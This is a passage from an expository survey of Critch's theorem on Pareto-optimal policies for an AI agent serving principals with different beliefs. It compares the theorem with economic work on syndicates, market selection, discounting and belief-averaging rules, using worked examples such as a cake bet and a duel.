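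Fixed weights don't always produce a policy that both owners would reject. In this example they do when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, which is where someone trying to treat the owners evenly would set it. Both owners then expect 20 and could have had 27. If r is below 1/3, Alice would prefer the bet, but Bob would not, because he gets 30 without it. The policy in that case is the first row of the table, so it is Pareto-optimal.

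At a weight of exactly 1/3, the fixed-weight robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could break the tie by colour. If it halves a red cake and gives Bob a green one, the result is the second row of the table, which is Pareto-optimal and a partial bet. But no way of breaking the tie gives Alice more than 20, so the robot still cannot make the full bet.

One NIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair policy to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side. Critch agrees that Pareto optimality isn't enough by itself and lists further conditions a negotiated policy should meet, such as giving each side at least what it could get without an agreement. If each owner could get half a cake, worth 20, elsewhere, the bet would be the only one of the five policies that meets this condition.

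### Can an owner gain by misstating their beliefs?

The rule uses the principals' real priors, and in practice the robot would probably have to ask for them. One NIPS reviewer thought the rule itself would discourage principals from misreporting their priors, because a principal gains weight by supplying a model that predicts well.

In the cake example, Alice can gain by misreporting her belief. She is 90% sure that the cake is red, but says she is only 50% sure, while Bob answers honestly and the starting weights are equal. If the cake is red, Alice's share of the weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, so she still gets the whole cake. If it is green, her share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36, which is just above 1/3, so the robot halves the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27, while Bob's expectation falls from 27 to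 18.

She gains because she had stated more confidence in red than she needed to win the red cake. Moving some of that probability to green protects her if the cake is green, but leaves Bob worse off. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems, noting that owners might misstate their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement.

### How the rule fits with the impossibility theorem

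According to the impossibility theorem, an agent with one belief and one utility function can't satisfy the Pareto principle for both Alice and Bob unless it copies one of them. Yet in the mixture problem the robot has one prior and one utility function, and gives weight to both owners. The two results are compatible because the robot's utility depends on whose model is true. A whole cake for Alice is worth 30 if the coin picked Alice and 0 if it picked Bob. This violates state-independence, which the impossibility theorem assumes.

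The robot never sees the coin, but the cake's colour is evidence about it. The expected utility of giving Alice everything is 27 after a red cake and 3 after a green one. An observer who doesn't know about the coin would think the robot cares more about Alice when cakes are red.

The state-by-state sum from the previous section falls outside the theorem for the same reason. Mongin proves that if an agent has preferences over all acts, Pareto indifference requires those preferences to follow this sum, apart from a constant. Critch needs no assumptions about the agent's preferences, because he asks only which policies are Pareto-optimal.

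Critch describes the fictional coin as linking "is" and "ought", so that either the world follows Alice's model and her utility function is the correct one to pursue, or the world follows Bob's model and his is. Many philosophers would call this confused, since a red cake is no evidence that Alice's wishes matter more than Bob's. Critch still finds the idea suggestive, because people often report that observing the world has helped them answer a moral question. He thinks that if someone's choices came from a mixture of several outlooks, each pairing beliefs with values, shifting between them might feel like finding such an answer.

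Alice's and Bob's utility functions stay fixed. The robot shifts weight between them only because both owners expected, based on their own beliefs, to do better under a policy that does so.

### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

The usual alternative is to average the owners' probabilities into one belief and their utilities into one utility function, as Gilboa and colleagues recommend. We can describe this with coins as well. The mixture problem has one coin, which decides both whose model is true and whose utility counts. Separate averaging uses two independent coins, one for the model and one for the utility function. With fair coins, the two robots maximize

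one coin: ½E₁[U₁] + ½E₂[U₂]

two coins: ¼E₁[U₁] + ¼E₁[U₂] + ¼E₂[U₁] + ¼E₂[U₂].

The second formula has two extra terms. E₁[U₂] is how well Alice expects Bob to do, and E₂[U₁] is how well Bob expects Alice to do. In the cake example, each owner expects 27 from the bet but thinks the other will get only 3. The bet therefore scores 27 with one coin and (27 + 3 + 3 + 27) / 4 = 15 with two. Halving the cake scores 20 either way, so the two-coin robot halves it.

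Both robots make the same forecasts. Before looking, each gives red a probability of 0.5, the average of the owners' probabilities. After seeing red, each gives Alice's model a probability of 0.9. The one-coin robot then gives her utility function a weight of 0.9 too. The two-coin robot leaves that weight at 0.5, because the colour is evidence only about the coin that picked the model. If the owners share a model, the extra terms duplicate the others and both formulas reduce to Harsanyi's.

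A practical advantage of separate averaging is that its two coins can have different weights, so a designer could rely mostly on Alice for facts and still count both owners' wishes equally. The one-coin robot can't do this because a single number sets both how much it trusts Alice's model and how much her utility counts.

The drawback is that the two-coin robot sometimes rejects a policy that both owners prefer. Gilboa and colleagues credit the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with a similar example from 1968, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option, but their average beliefs and average utilities favour another. Raiffa thought the averages were right. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* also averages beliefs and utilities separately, and replaces the standard Pareto condition with one that counts unanimity only under beliefs that society considers reasonable.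 In Critch's theorem, the owners' agreement counts however they reached it.

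## How fast and how far the weights move over time

The robot in the cake example makes one observation, so the weights on Alice and Bob change once. A robot that runs for months makes thousands of observations, and small differences between its owners' forecasts can add up until one owner has nearly all the weight.

Suppose the robot checks the weather every morning before it chooses between X, Y and Z for the day. Alice thinks each day has a 0.7 chance of rain, regardless of earlier weather, and Bob thinks the chance is 0.5. Each rainy morning multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each dry morning multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

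### Log odds and drift

Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions:

log(W₁/W₂) = log(w₁/w₂) + Σ log(p₁(o)/p₂(o)).

w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and W₁ and W₂ are the current ones. The sum runs over the observations so far, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that Alice's and Bob's models assigned to observation o, given the earlier ones. The left-hand side is the log odds. With natural logarithms, a rainy morning adds 0.336 to the log odds and a dry one subtracts 0.511.

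If Alice is right that it rains on 70% of days, the average change per day, called the drift, is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or about 0.082. After 28 days it adds up to 2.3, which turns equal weights into a ratio of about 10 to 1. After 100 days the ratio is about 3,700 to 1.

Those are typical values, and luck matters a lot early on. Alice needs at least 17 rainy mornings out of 28 to be ahead, and she has about a 10% chance of getting fewer. After 100 days, Bob has about a 2% chance of still being ahead.

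The robot's behaviour changes sooner than you would expect from these ratios. It works only for Alice once her share of the weight passes 0.6, which can happen after just two rainy mornings at the start. If the first morning is dry, her share falls to 0.375 and the robot works for Bob the whole day.

Bob expects the drift to go the other way. If it rained on half of all days, as he believes, the log odds would move in his favour by 0.087 a day.

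### What determines the drift

Let p be the true probabilities and q someone's forecast. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p is

D(p, q) = Σ p(o) × log(p(o)/q(o)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations. It is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. Since log(p₁/p₂) equals log(p/p₂) − log(p/p₁), the drift towards Alice is

D(p, p₂) − D(p, p₁),

which is Bob's divergence from the truth minus hers. In the example hers is zero and his is 0.082.

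For small errors, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error. If Bob said 0.6 instead of 0.5, halving his error, Alice's lead would take about 107 days to reach 10 to 1 instead of 28. If he said 0.69, it would take about 9,800 days, or 27 years. Large disagreements therefore shift the weights quickly, but small ones have little effect within a robot's working life.

When both owners are wrong, weight moves to the one with the smaller divergence, who isn't always the one whose estimate is numerically closer to the true rate. Suppose the true rate is still 0.7, but Alice says 0.9 and Bob says 0.5. They are off by the same amount, yet Alice's divergence is 0.154 and Bob's is 0.082. Alice's is larger because she is too confident of rain, and every dry morning divides her weight relative to Bob's by five. Bob is typically ahead by 10 to 1 after about 32 days.

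In this example, the robot's forecast in the mixture problem is the average of the owners' forecasts, weighted by their current weights. With equal weights it starts at 0.7, which is correct. As Bob gains weight it moves to 0.5, so the forecast gets worse as the robot gathers evidence. The rule can only shift weight among the models it was given, so a model can gain all the weight without being accurate.

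If the divergences are equal, the log odds have no drift. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and Alice puts the daily chance of rain at 0.7 while Bob puts it at 0.3. The log odds then move up or down by 0.85 each day with equal probability. They never settle, and if the robot runs long enough, each owner will hold nearly all the weight at some point and then lose it again.

An owner who doesn't know the rate can lose less weight by stating that uncertainty. Suppose Bob treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, and his model learns from the robot's observations. After 100 days with 70 rainy mornings, the weights favor Alice by only about 9 to 1, compared with 3,700 to 1 if Bob had held to a rate of 0.5.

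### Events that a principal thought impossible

At the opposite extreme, one owner gives some event a probability of zero. If the event happens, that owner's likelihood becomes zero, and because a likelihood is a product, later observations can't raise it again. From then on the robot serves only the other owner, however well the first owner had predicted everything else.

If both owners ruled the event out, both terms in the robot's objective are zero for every action. Critch and Russell note that what an optimal policy does after such a history "can be anything". Neither owner thought the policy would ever reach that point, so neither had any reason to care what it did there. A designer would therefore need a separate instruction for events that both owners ruled out.

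### The grid-world experiment

In an experiment by Desai and colleagues, the weights shift both gradually and instantly. They adapted FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid, and marked some squares as goal 1 and others as goal 2. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 0.2 chance of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose.

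The best move depends on the agent's position and on the current weights, which can take infinitely many values. Desai and colleagues therefore used point-based value iteration, an approximate method that computes plans at a finite set of belief points, in this case 331, and uses those plans for all other beliefs.

In the first run, the agent was in a world where every move succeeds. It set off towards goal 2 in the top-right corner. Each successful move multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. By the ninth frame the agent had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned downwards, towards goal 1. The likelihood ratio was then 1.25⁸, or about 6. If the principals had started with equal weights, the first principal's share would have been 0.86 by then.

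The same policy then ran in the slippery world. When the first move failed, the first principal's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

Eight successes thus multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 6, while a single slip permanently reduced it to zero. If the first principal's model had allowed a 0.01 chance of failure, eight successes would still have multiplied that weight by 5.5, and a slip would only have divided it by 20 (assuming that both models agree about where a failed move leads).

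Desai and colleagues also studied when the losing principal would notice they were losing, because a principal who expects nothing more from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating. From each point along the two paths, they simulated 100 runs in the loser's own model and averaged the rewards. In the first world, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the ninth frame, since this principal expects one move in five to fail and any failure would give them all the weight. Those expectations fell sharply when the agent turned. In the slippery world, the first principal knew after one move that the agent would never go to goal 1.

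The conference reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues found its experiment thin. One pointed out that the problem has very few states and that both principals' models are fully observed, although the theory is about partial observation. The point about observation is only partly fair, because the agent can see its position but not which principal's model is true. Another reviewer wanted tests in other environments and a more significant application. The previous section covered the objection that the agent does no learning.

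The larger limitation is that one principal's model was exactly right in each world. The runs illustrate an already proven theorem and don't cover cases where both principals are wrong or where the evidence alternately favors each one.

### What economists had already worked out

Economists had studied groups with conflicting beliefs for half a century before Critch's theorem. A syndicate is a group that shares the proceeds of risky decisions. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, Wilson (1967) found a Pareto-optimal policy for a syndicate that makes these decisions one after another. In the special case Wilson solved, the group acts like one person whose probabilities and attitude to risk can be calculated from those of the members with explicit formulas.

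This does not contradict the impossibility theorem for principals who disagree about facts, because the members of a syndicate can settle their bets by dividing the money differently in each state. The group's combined preferences only have to cover the total.

Wilson then gave a more general account in *The theory of syndicates* (1968). Amershi and Stoeckenius corrected its main result in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983). If members' beliefs differ, linear contracts (roughly, a fixed fraction of the total for each member, adjusted by side payments) are sufficient but not always necessary for the group to form a syndicate.

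An even closer match to Critch's rule comes from research on market selection, the idea that markets shift wealth towards traders with accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, a conference draft, model an economy in which traders share a single good. At each date one of several states occurs, and nobody can influence which. As with the robot's policies, a Pareto-optimal allocation maximizes a weighted sum of expected utilities. For two equally patient traders, this requires that after every history h

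w₁ × L₁(h) × u₁′(c₁) = w₂ × L₂(h) × u₂′(c₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts they consume and u₁′ and u₂′ are their marginal utilities, the gains from consuming slightly more. If the two sides differed, moving some of the good from one trader to the other would raise the weighted sum.

The factors w₁L₁(h) and w₂L₂(h) are the shifting weights in Critch's theorem. Blume and Easley also give the log-odds formula, for traders whose utility is the logarithm of consumption. Each observation multiplies the ratio of two traders' wealth by their likelihood ratio. Blume and Easley point out, as Critch later did for the robot's weights, that a Bayesian updates the odds between hypotheses in the same way. The price of a bet on an event in this market is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

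The theorem's central idea predates 2017, but Critch extended it to an agent that sees only part of the world and whose actions affect both what happens next and what it observes. The utilities in his version need not be additive over time. This extension matters for AI because a robot does more than divide a fixed supply of goods.

The AI papers do not make the connection. Their related-work sections cover social choice and several kinds of multi-agent and multi-objective planning, and Critch writes that neither these works nor related ones deal with objectives that come from players with differing beliefs. Wilson calculated optimal policies for a special case of parties with different models in 1967, although one reviewer believed that Desai and colleagues were the first to calculate such policies.

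In the economic model, the path also depends on the shape of the utilities. If the robot could divide its day in any proportion and each owner's utility were the logarithm of their hours, Alice's fraction of the day would equal her share of the weight. At a weight ratio of 10 to 1 in her favor, she would get 91% of the day, and Bob would always get some time. With only X, Y and Z to choose from, Bob already gets nothing at 2 to 1.

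Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) shows that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only traders' beliefs and discount factors, not their attitudes to risk, determine who survives in the long run and who vanishes (their consumption shrinks towards zero). Other things being equal, Bayesians whose prior allows for the truth outlast traders whose beliefs never approach it, and among those Bayesians, the ones with fewer parameters to learn do best.

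*Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gave a counterexample to one of these results, a theorem that states a sufficient condition for a trader's share to vanish when traders learn and discount differently. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) added learning and consumption habits to the model and still largely confirmed market selection.

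These results depend on complete markets, where traders can bet on every event and competition therefore leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation. In incomplete markets, a trader with less accurate beliefs can come to dominate. Blume and Easley mention an overly optimistic trader who does so by saving too much. The equivalent for a robot would be a policy that wasn't designed to be Pareto-optimal and so can't settle some of its owners' bets.

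### Different discount rates

The weights can also drift when the owners agree about every fact but one is more patient. Suppose each day of delay multiplies the value of help by a discount factor of 0.9 for Alice and 0.99 for Bob. If the robot chooses Z every day forever, the total is worth 6 to Alice and 60 to Bob. If it works for Alice for the first ten days and for Bob from then on, the total is worth 6.5 to Alice and 90 to Bob. Both prefer the second plan, because Alice gets the early days, which matter most to her.

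In the weighted sum, help on day t has weight w₁ × 0.9ᵗ for Alice and w₂ × 0.99ᵗ for Bob. Alice's weight relative to Bob's is multiplied by 0.9/0.99 each day, so after ten days it is 0.39 of its starting value. With equal starting weights, the robot divides its first five days between them and then works only for Bob. Unlike the drift from forecasts, this shift doesn't depend on luck, so both owners can calculate it in advance.

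The two kinds of drift add together. Blume and Easley define a trader's survival index as

log(discount factor) − D(p, q),

where q is the trader's forecast, and show that anyone whose index is below the highest one vanishes. Combine the two examples, so that Alice correctly says 0.7 and has a discount factor of 0.9, while Bob says 0.5 and has a factor of 0.99. Her index is −0.105 and his is −0.092. Bob's patience slightly outweighs his bad forecasts, and in the long run the weight goes to the owner who is wrong.

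A trader who ties for the highest index can still vanish. If there are more than three possible states, this happens to a trader whose beliefs, measured in log odds, lie in the middle of the tied group. Even a trader whose beliefs are exactly right can vanish this way, if the others' greater patience offsets their errors.

### Why the agent's rewards must depend on history

Pitis proves that an agent cannot combine principals with different discount factors if it judges plans the same way every day. The proof assumes that the principals and the agent meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and that Pareto indifference holds. It also assumes dynamic consistency, meaning that today's preferences about what to do tomorrow match tomorrow's preferences. Finally, it assumes that the method of combining preferences works for any preferences the principals have and gives every principal some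 influence.

Under these assumptions, the value of an action followed by a plan is the immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of the plan from tomorrow. Take two plans that start with the same action today and differ from tomorrow on. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in their value to Alice and Bob, as judged tomorrow, and let γ₁, γ₂ and γ₀ be the discount factors of Alice, Bob and the agent. We can compute the difference for the agent in two ways:

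- Discount each owner's difference to today and then apply Harsanyi's theorem, which gives w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂.
- Apply Harsanyi's theorem tomorrow and then discount the result to today, which gives γ₀ × (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂).

The two answers must be equal. If Alice is indifferent between the plans and Bob is not, then d₁ = 0, so γ₀ = γ₂. Similarly, a pair of plans that matters only to Alice gives γ₀ = γ₁. The agent can therefore exist only if Alice and Bob have the same discount factor.

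The calculation used the same weights tomorrow as today. Pitis shows that the conflict disappears if tomorrow's weights are proportional to w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. But the agent's reward for helping Alice then depends on what came before, not only on the current state and action, so it is non-Markovian.

The agent can keep one extra number for each principal instead of storing its full history. At every step, it multiplies that number by the principal's discount factor divided by γ₀. If the discount factors are constant, the agent only needs to count the steps. Pitis also lets them vary with the state and the action, and then the numbers depend on the path the agent took. A likelihood is also a running product, so a robot could multiply it with the discounting term to get a single weight for each owner.

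Pitis is uneasy about where dynamic consistency leads. It gives the preferences of the first day authority over every later day, so a long-lived agent could still be carrying out the wishes of its owners' ancestors. As a compromise, he proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent updates each stored number as usual and then pulls it part of the way back:

new number = η × (updated number) + (1 − η) × (starting weight).

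The agent keeps the original plan forever if η = 1 and starts over at every step if η = 0. If preferences change, the second term includes each generation's starting weights.

If Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 1 and γ₀ is 0.99, Bob's weight stays at 1. Without the correction, Alice's would fall towards zero. With η = 0.9 it levels off at 0.55, and the robot ends up working only for Bob. With η = 0.8 it levels off at 0.73, and the robot ends up dividing its days between them. These figures depend on γ₀, which the axioms don't determine, and Pitis regards choosing it as an ethical question.

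His own test uses a version of the earlier work-and-play example in which the agent gradually comes to value only occasional play. The original plan is worth 3.200 by the first day's preferences. With η = 0.98, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.198 by the same preferences. The loss is small because those preferences place very little value on anything 50 steps away. It would be larger if they were more patient.

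## Whether agreement based on conflicting beliefs should bind the agent

Under Critch's rule, the robot respects every preference that Alice and Bob share, even if they share it only because they disagree about the facts. In the cake bet, Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green, so both want the robot to give it to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Several economists argue that an agent has no reason to act on this kind of agreement. If they are right, the robot can have a single set of beliefs and a single utility function, and the weight on each owner's wishes doesn't have to depend on how accurate that owner's forecasts prove to be.

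### The duel

In a 2004 paper, Gilboa and colleagues imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either could back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who wins with probability p has an expected utility of p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5, so he should fight only if p is above 5/6. Each is at least 85% sure he will win, so both prefer to fight. Under the full Pareto principle, anyone choosing on their behalf must prefer the duel too. But the two probabilities of winning can't add up to more than 1, so at most one of the men is right to fight.

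The men's agreement to fight is an example of spurious unanimity. They want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs, and the two disagreements cancel out. If their beliefs were similar, they would not fight.

The cake bet has the same structure. If p is the probability that the cake is red, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob, which always totals 30. Halving the cake is worth 20 to each of them, for a total of 40. Alice is right to prefer the bet only if p is above 2/3, and Bob only if p is below 1/3. At least one of them is therefore mistaken, and if p is between 1/3 and 2/3, both are. This conclusion doesn't require comparing Alice's utility with Bob's, because each threshold depends only on one owner's preferences.

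People can also agree spuriously on a procedure. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Both groups back a two-thirds majority rule because each expects to win under it.

### Do conflicting reasons count?

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, that agreements based on conflicting beliefs have no authority. Someone who chooses for a society needs reasons beyond the fact that people prefer an option, because they may have overlooked some of its consequences or may just be expressing a taste. But under the Pareto principle the chooser can't bring in outside reasons, so only the people's own reasons are left. If these conflict, the principle gives no way to choose between them.

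Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country and a fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country wants the bridge because it dislikes the old way of life and expects foreign goods and people to end it. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. An international organization would pay for the bridge if the people agreed. Mongin thinks the organization should not treat this agreement as a reason to build, but he doesn't conclude that it should refuse, only that it has to decide on other grounds. Gilboa and colleagues likewise claim only that the men's agreement to duel can't justify the duel.

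Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, any two people who have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders agree spuriously about infinitely many choices.

Mongin also applies the argument to cases where nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first effect and put up with the second, while sentimentalists want the second and put up with the first. Mongin thinks their agreement is spurious too. This seems to prove too much, because most bargains depend on people valuing the same things differently.

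Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, make a better distinction by comparing two trades. In the first, one person likes apples twice as much as bananas, the other likes bananas twice as much as apples, and they swap fruit. In the second, Ann thinks that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year with probability 2/3, Bill says 1/3, and they bet a dollar each. The equations for the two trades are identical, and everyone expects to gain in both. But tastes can't be wrong, whereas Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil. On this view, the problem with the cake bet is that it depends on somebody's mistake, not that Alice and Bob want different things.

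### Counting agreement only where beliefs agree

The 2004 rule of Gilboa and colleagues applies the Pareto principle only to policies whose outcome probabilities all the principals agree on. If all the principals are indifferent between two such policies, the agent must be indifferent too. The rule covers a choice between halving the cake and tossing a fair coin for it, but not the bet, because Alice and Bob disagree about who will probably get the cake.

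By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions. More surprisingly, the same rule makes the agent's belief a weighted sum of the principals' beliefs. The proof has three steps.

1. Take an event that every principal considers exactly as likely as not. Betting on it and betting against it, for the same prizes, amount to the same lottery for all of them. The agent must be indifferent between the two bets, so it must also give the event a probability of ½.
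2. Take two events, E and F, that each principal considers equally likely. For example, Alice might give both 0.7 and Bob might give both 0.2. Toss a coin that everyone, including the agent, considers fair. Let G be the event that the coin lands heads and F happens, or lands tails and E does not. A principal who gives E and F probability p gives G ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. By the first step, the agent must give G ½ too, which is possible only if it also considers E and F equally likely.
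3. The agent's probability for an event therefore depends only on the principals' probabilities for it. Mixing events with a coin mixes all these probabilities in the same proportions, so the last step of Harsanyi's proof applies again.

For Alice and Bob the result is

p₀ = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂, with v₁ + v₂ = 1.

The belief weights v₁ and v₂ can differ from the weights on the owners' utilities. If the two belief weights are equal and the two utility weights are equal, the robot gives red a probability of 0.5 and halves the cake.

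The averaging rule doesn't guarantee a true average, because its weights can be negative. With v₁ = 1.1 and v₂ = −0.1, the robot would give red a probability of 0.98, although neither owner gives it more than 0.9. Gilboa and colleagues note that extra conditions can make the weights positive.

They also wanted a possibility result for a political reason. If nobody could combine the preferences of a whole society, a ruling party might feel excused from trying and ignore the minority.

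### Equal weights for beliefs and utilities

The 2004 rule still lets the designer choose new weights for every group of principals. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, points out that the rule may therefore not exclude any utility function. If there are at least as many principals as outcomes, any utility function is typically some weighted sum of the principals' utility functions.

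Brandl's solution is to require consistency between groups with different preferences. The most important condition concerns a principal who starts out indifferent to everything. Suppose the agent is indifferent between policies f and g, and this principal then comes to prefer f. If the principal and the agent agree on the probabilities of both policies' outcomes, the agent should now prefer f too. A second condition, a weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, lets the agent ignore preferences about a policy if some other policy on the list is exactly as good for every principal.

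The other four conditions are milder. The agent is indifferent to everything if all the principals are, no principal can impose a belief on it, small changes in preferences have small effects, and the principals' names don't matter. The six conditions allow only one rule, except where all the principals' utility functions are the same or exactly opposite. Under this rule, the agent averages the beliefs of every principal who cares about anything, rescales their utilities to the range 0 to 1, and adds them up.

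In the cake example, halving then scores 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.33 and the bet scores 1, so the robot halves the cake. Brandl's proof needs at least three principals and four outcomes, and the case of two principals is open. Adding a third owner who is indifferent to everything would be enough to meet the requirement of three principals.

Brandl contrasts this rule with one that Yves Sprumont derived in 2019. Sprumont keeps the full Pareto principle and doesn't require the agent to have a single belief. The agent again rescales the utilities to the range 0 to 1 and adds them, but it calculates each principal's expected utility from that principal's own beliefs. This rule is Critch's objective with starting weights fixed by range scaling. Under it, the bet scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and the robot makes it.

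A robot that averages its owners' beliefs also has to decide when to do it. Suppose a neighbour who is right 80% of the time reports that the cake is red. If the robot averages the owners' beliefs before the report, its probability that the cake is red rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the owners hear the report first, Alice's probability becomes 0.97 and Bob's 0.31, and the average is only 0.64. The robot can avoid this conflict by averaging once, at the start, and then updating that average as evidence arrives. It can also use a geometric mean, a solution Brandl credits to Franz Dietrich, which multiplies the owners' probabilities and takes a root. This gives 0.8 in either order.

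### No-Betting Pareto

The 2004 rule disregards every agreement that involves a difference in beliefs, including harmless ones. Gilboa and colleagues proposed a less restrictive rule in the 2013 paper. One policy beats another if two conditions hold:

- every principal whom the choice affects prefers it by their own beliefs;
- some single belief exists under which all of them would still prefer it.

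Nobody has to hold this shared belief.

Their example of an acceptable deal is a start-up that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. Agnes, the founder, thinks it will succeed with probability 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the probability is only 0.3 but will put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. He gains $5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so the deal is worth making for him at any probability above 1/6. Agnes risks nothing, so the deal would be worth making for both of them if they shared any probability above 1/6, and it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

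The cake bet fails this test because no probability of red is both above 2/3 and below 1/3. But the same policy could pass if tastes were different. Suppose green cake is worth 0 to Alice. Then giving her the whole cake if it is red, and Bob the whole cake if it is green, is better for both by their own beliefs than always halving it. It is also better for both at a shared probability of 0.2 for red, where Alice expects 6 instead of 4 and Bob expects 24 instead of 20.

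Gilboa and colleagues prove that the second half of the test doesn't require knowing anyone's beliefs. A suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected principals, the new policy gives a higher weighted sum of utilities in at least one state. With equal weights, the cake bet totals 30 for either colour, compared with 40 for halving the cake, so the bet fails. The duel totals −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 for calling it off, so it fails too. A principal can't influence this part of the test by misstating a belief, as Alice could under Critch's rule.

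A weakness is that the result depends on the list of states. Suppose someone adds a clause to the cake bet under which, if the cake is blue, the robot will fetch a second one and give each owner a whole cake. Alice and Bob are both certain that the cake isn't blue. But if blue had a probability of ½ and the other colours ¼ each, both would expect 22.5 from the amended bet and 20 from halving, so the bet now passes.

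Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this with a related criterion that considers only averages of the principals' actual beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues reply that when people's beliefs conflict, some of them must be wrong, and the beliefs they share may be wrong too. For a robot, considering only these averages seems safer, because otherwise an owner could get almost any bet approved by adding a clause about an impossible event.

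No-Betting Pareto also doesn't determine what the robot should do, because it ranks neither the cake bet nor halving above the other and so leaves both acceptable. Gilboa and colleagues say that a country deciding whether to build nuclear power plants or go to war needs a complete ranking, which the 2004 rule can provide. They designed No-Betting Pareto for judging particular trades, but a robot that has to choose is in a position more like the country's.

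### Results from 2025 and 2026

Kurata and Nakamura extend the averaging approach to principals who state ranges of probabilities. One condition they use, adapted from work by Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu, counts an agreement only if each principal would still prefer the policy under any other principal's beliefs. The trade in which Alice dislikes green cake would fail this test, because Bob would expect only 3 from it under Alice's beliefs. If the principals have exact probabilities and all rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way, this stricter test ensures that an agent's single belief is an average of theirs, with no negative weights.

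Their main result covers what the agent should do when principals are unsure. Suppose two politicians each value a reform at 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other. The reform is at least as good as the status quo only if the first state has a probability of 0.7 or more. One politician puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other puts it between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither is willing to endorse the reform. An earlier rule by Danan and colleagues would still allow the agent to adopt a probability of 0.8 and choose the reform.

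Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by requiring that the agent not judge the reform at least as good as the alternative if the principals have the same tastes about the outcomes and none of them judges it so. They prove that, for any choice of one probability from each principal's range, the agent's range must then contain some average of the chosen probabilities. In this example, the agent's range must include at least one probability between 0.3 and 0.6. If all the principals have the same range, this condition and the earlier rule together require the agent to adopt exactly that range.

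In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Mori (2026) derives belief averaging without the Pareto principle. Mori instead requires society to follow a person's preference when two options differ only in what happens to that person. Under certain assumptions, society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of what people want for themselves, and their wishes for others can affect only the weights. When people have different beliefs, a modified version of this condition makes society's belief a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to 1.

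### The case for honouring the bets

These rules assume that the principals will accept the agent's decisions. They may instead refuse to share an agent that overrides their beliefs.

Suppose Alice and Bob could each build a robot and race for the whole cake. Racing would lower each one's utility by 5, and each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects 0.9 × 30 − 5 = 22. Both would therefore refuse a shared robot that halves the cake, because half is worth only 20 to each of them. Both would accept a shared robot that bets on the colour, which each values at 27. Under any single set of beliefs, their expected utilities total 40 if the cake is halved, 30 with the bet on the colour and 20 with the race. A robot that refuses to bet on the colour may thus lead its owners to make a worse bet, on who will win the race.

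Critch gave a similar defence in a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. People compare a shared plan with the best they could do without an agreement, and nobody knows exactly how good the other side thinks its own alternative is. Any improvement that the plan leaves unused raises the risk that someone will needlessly reject the agreement. Critch hopes shared control will prevent conflicts including physical wars and wars over technical standards.

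This argument is strong when the principals can leave and their rivalry would be harmful, but much weaker when they have nowhere else to go. It also supports the bet only as something worth accepting to secure cooperation, so it gives no reason for such bets between principals who would have accepted half a cake anyway.

Filan also defended the rule by arguing that people already accept institutions, such as the stock market, in which better-informed traders gain at the expense of others. Critch doubted that people do accept them, pointing to the Occupy Wall Street protests. He agreed that the stock market encourages better prediction, but objected that it gives a lot of resources to whoever already predicts well. Filan replied that ordinary savers can buy an index fund without knowing anything about individual companies. Principals under Critch's rule have no obvious equivalent to an index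 fund, because everyone has to supply a model and the worse forecasters lose influence.

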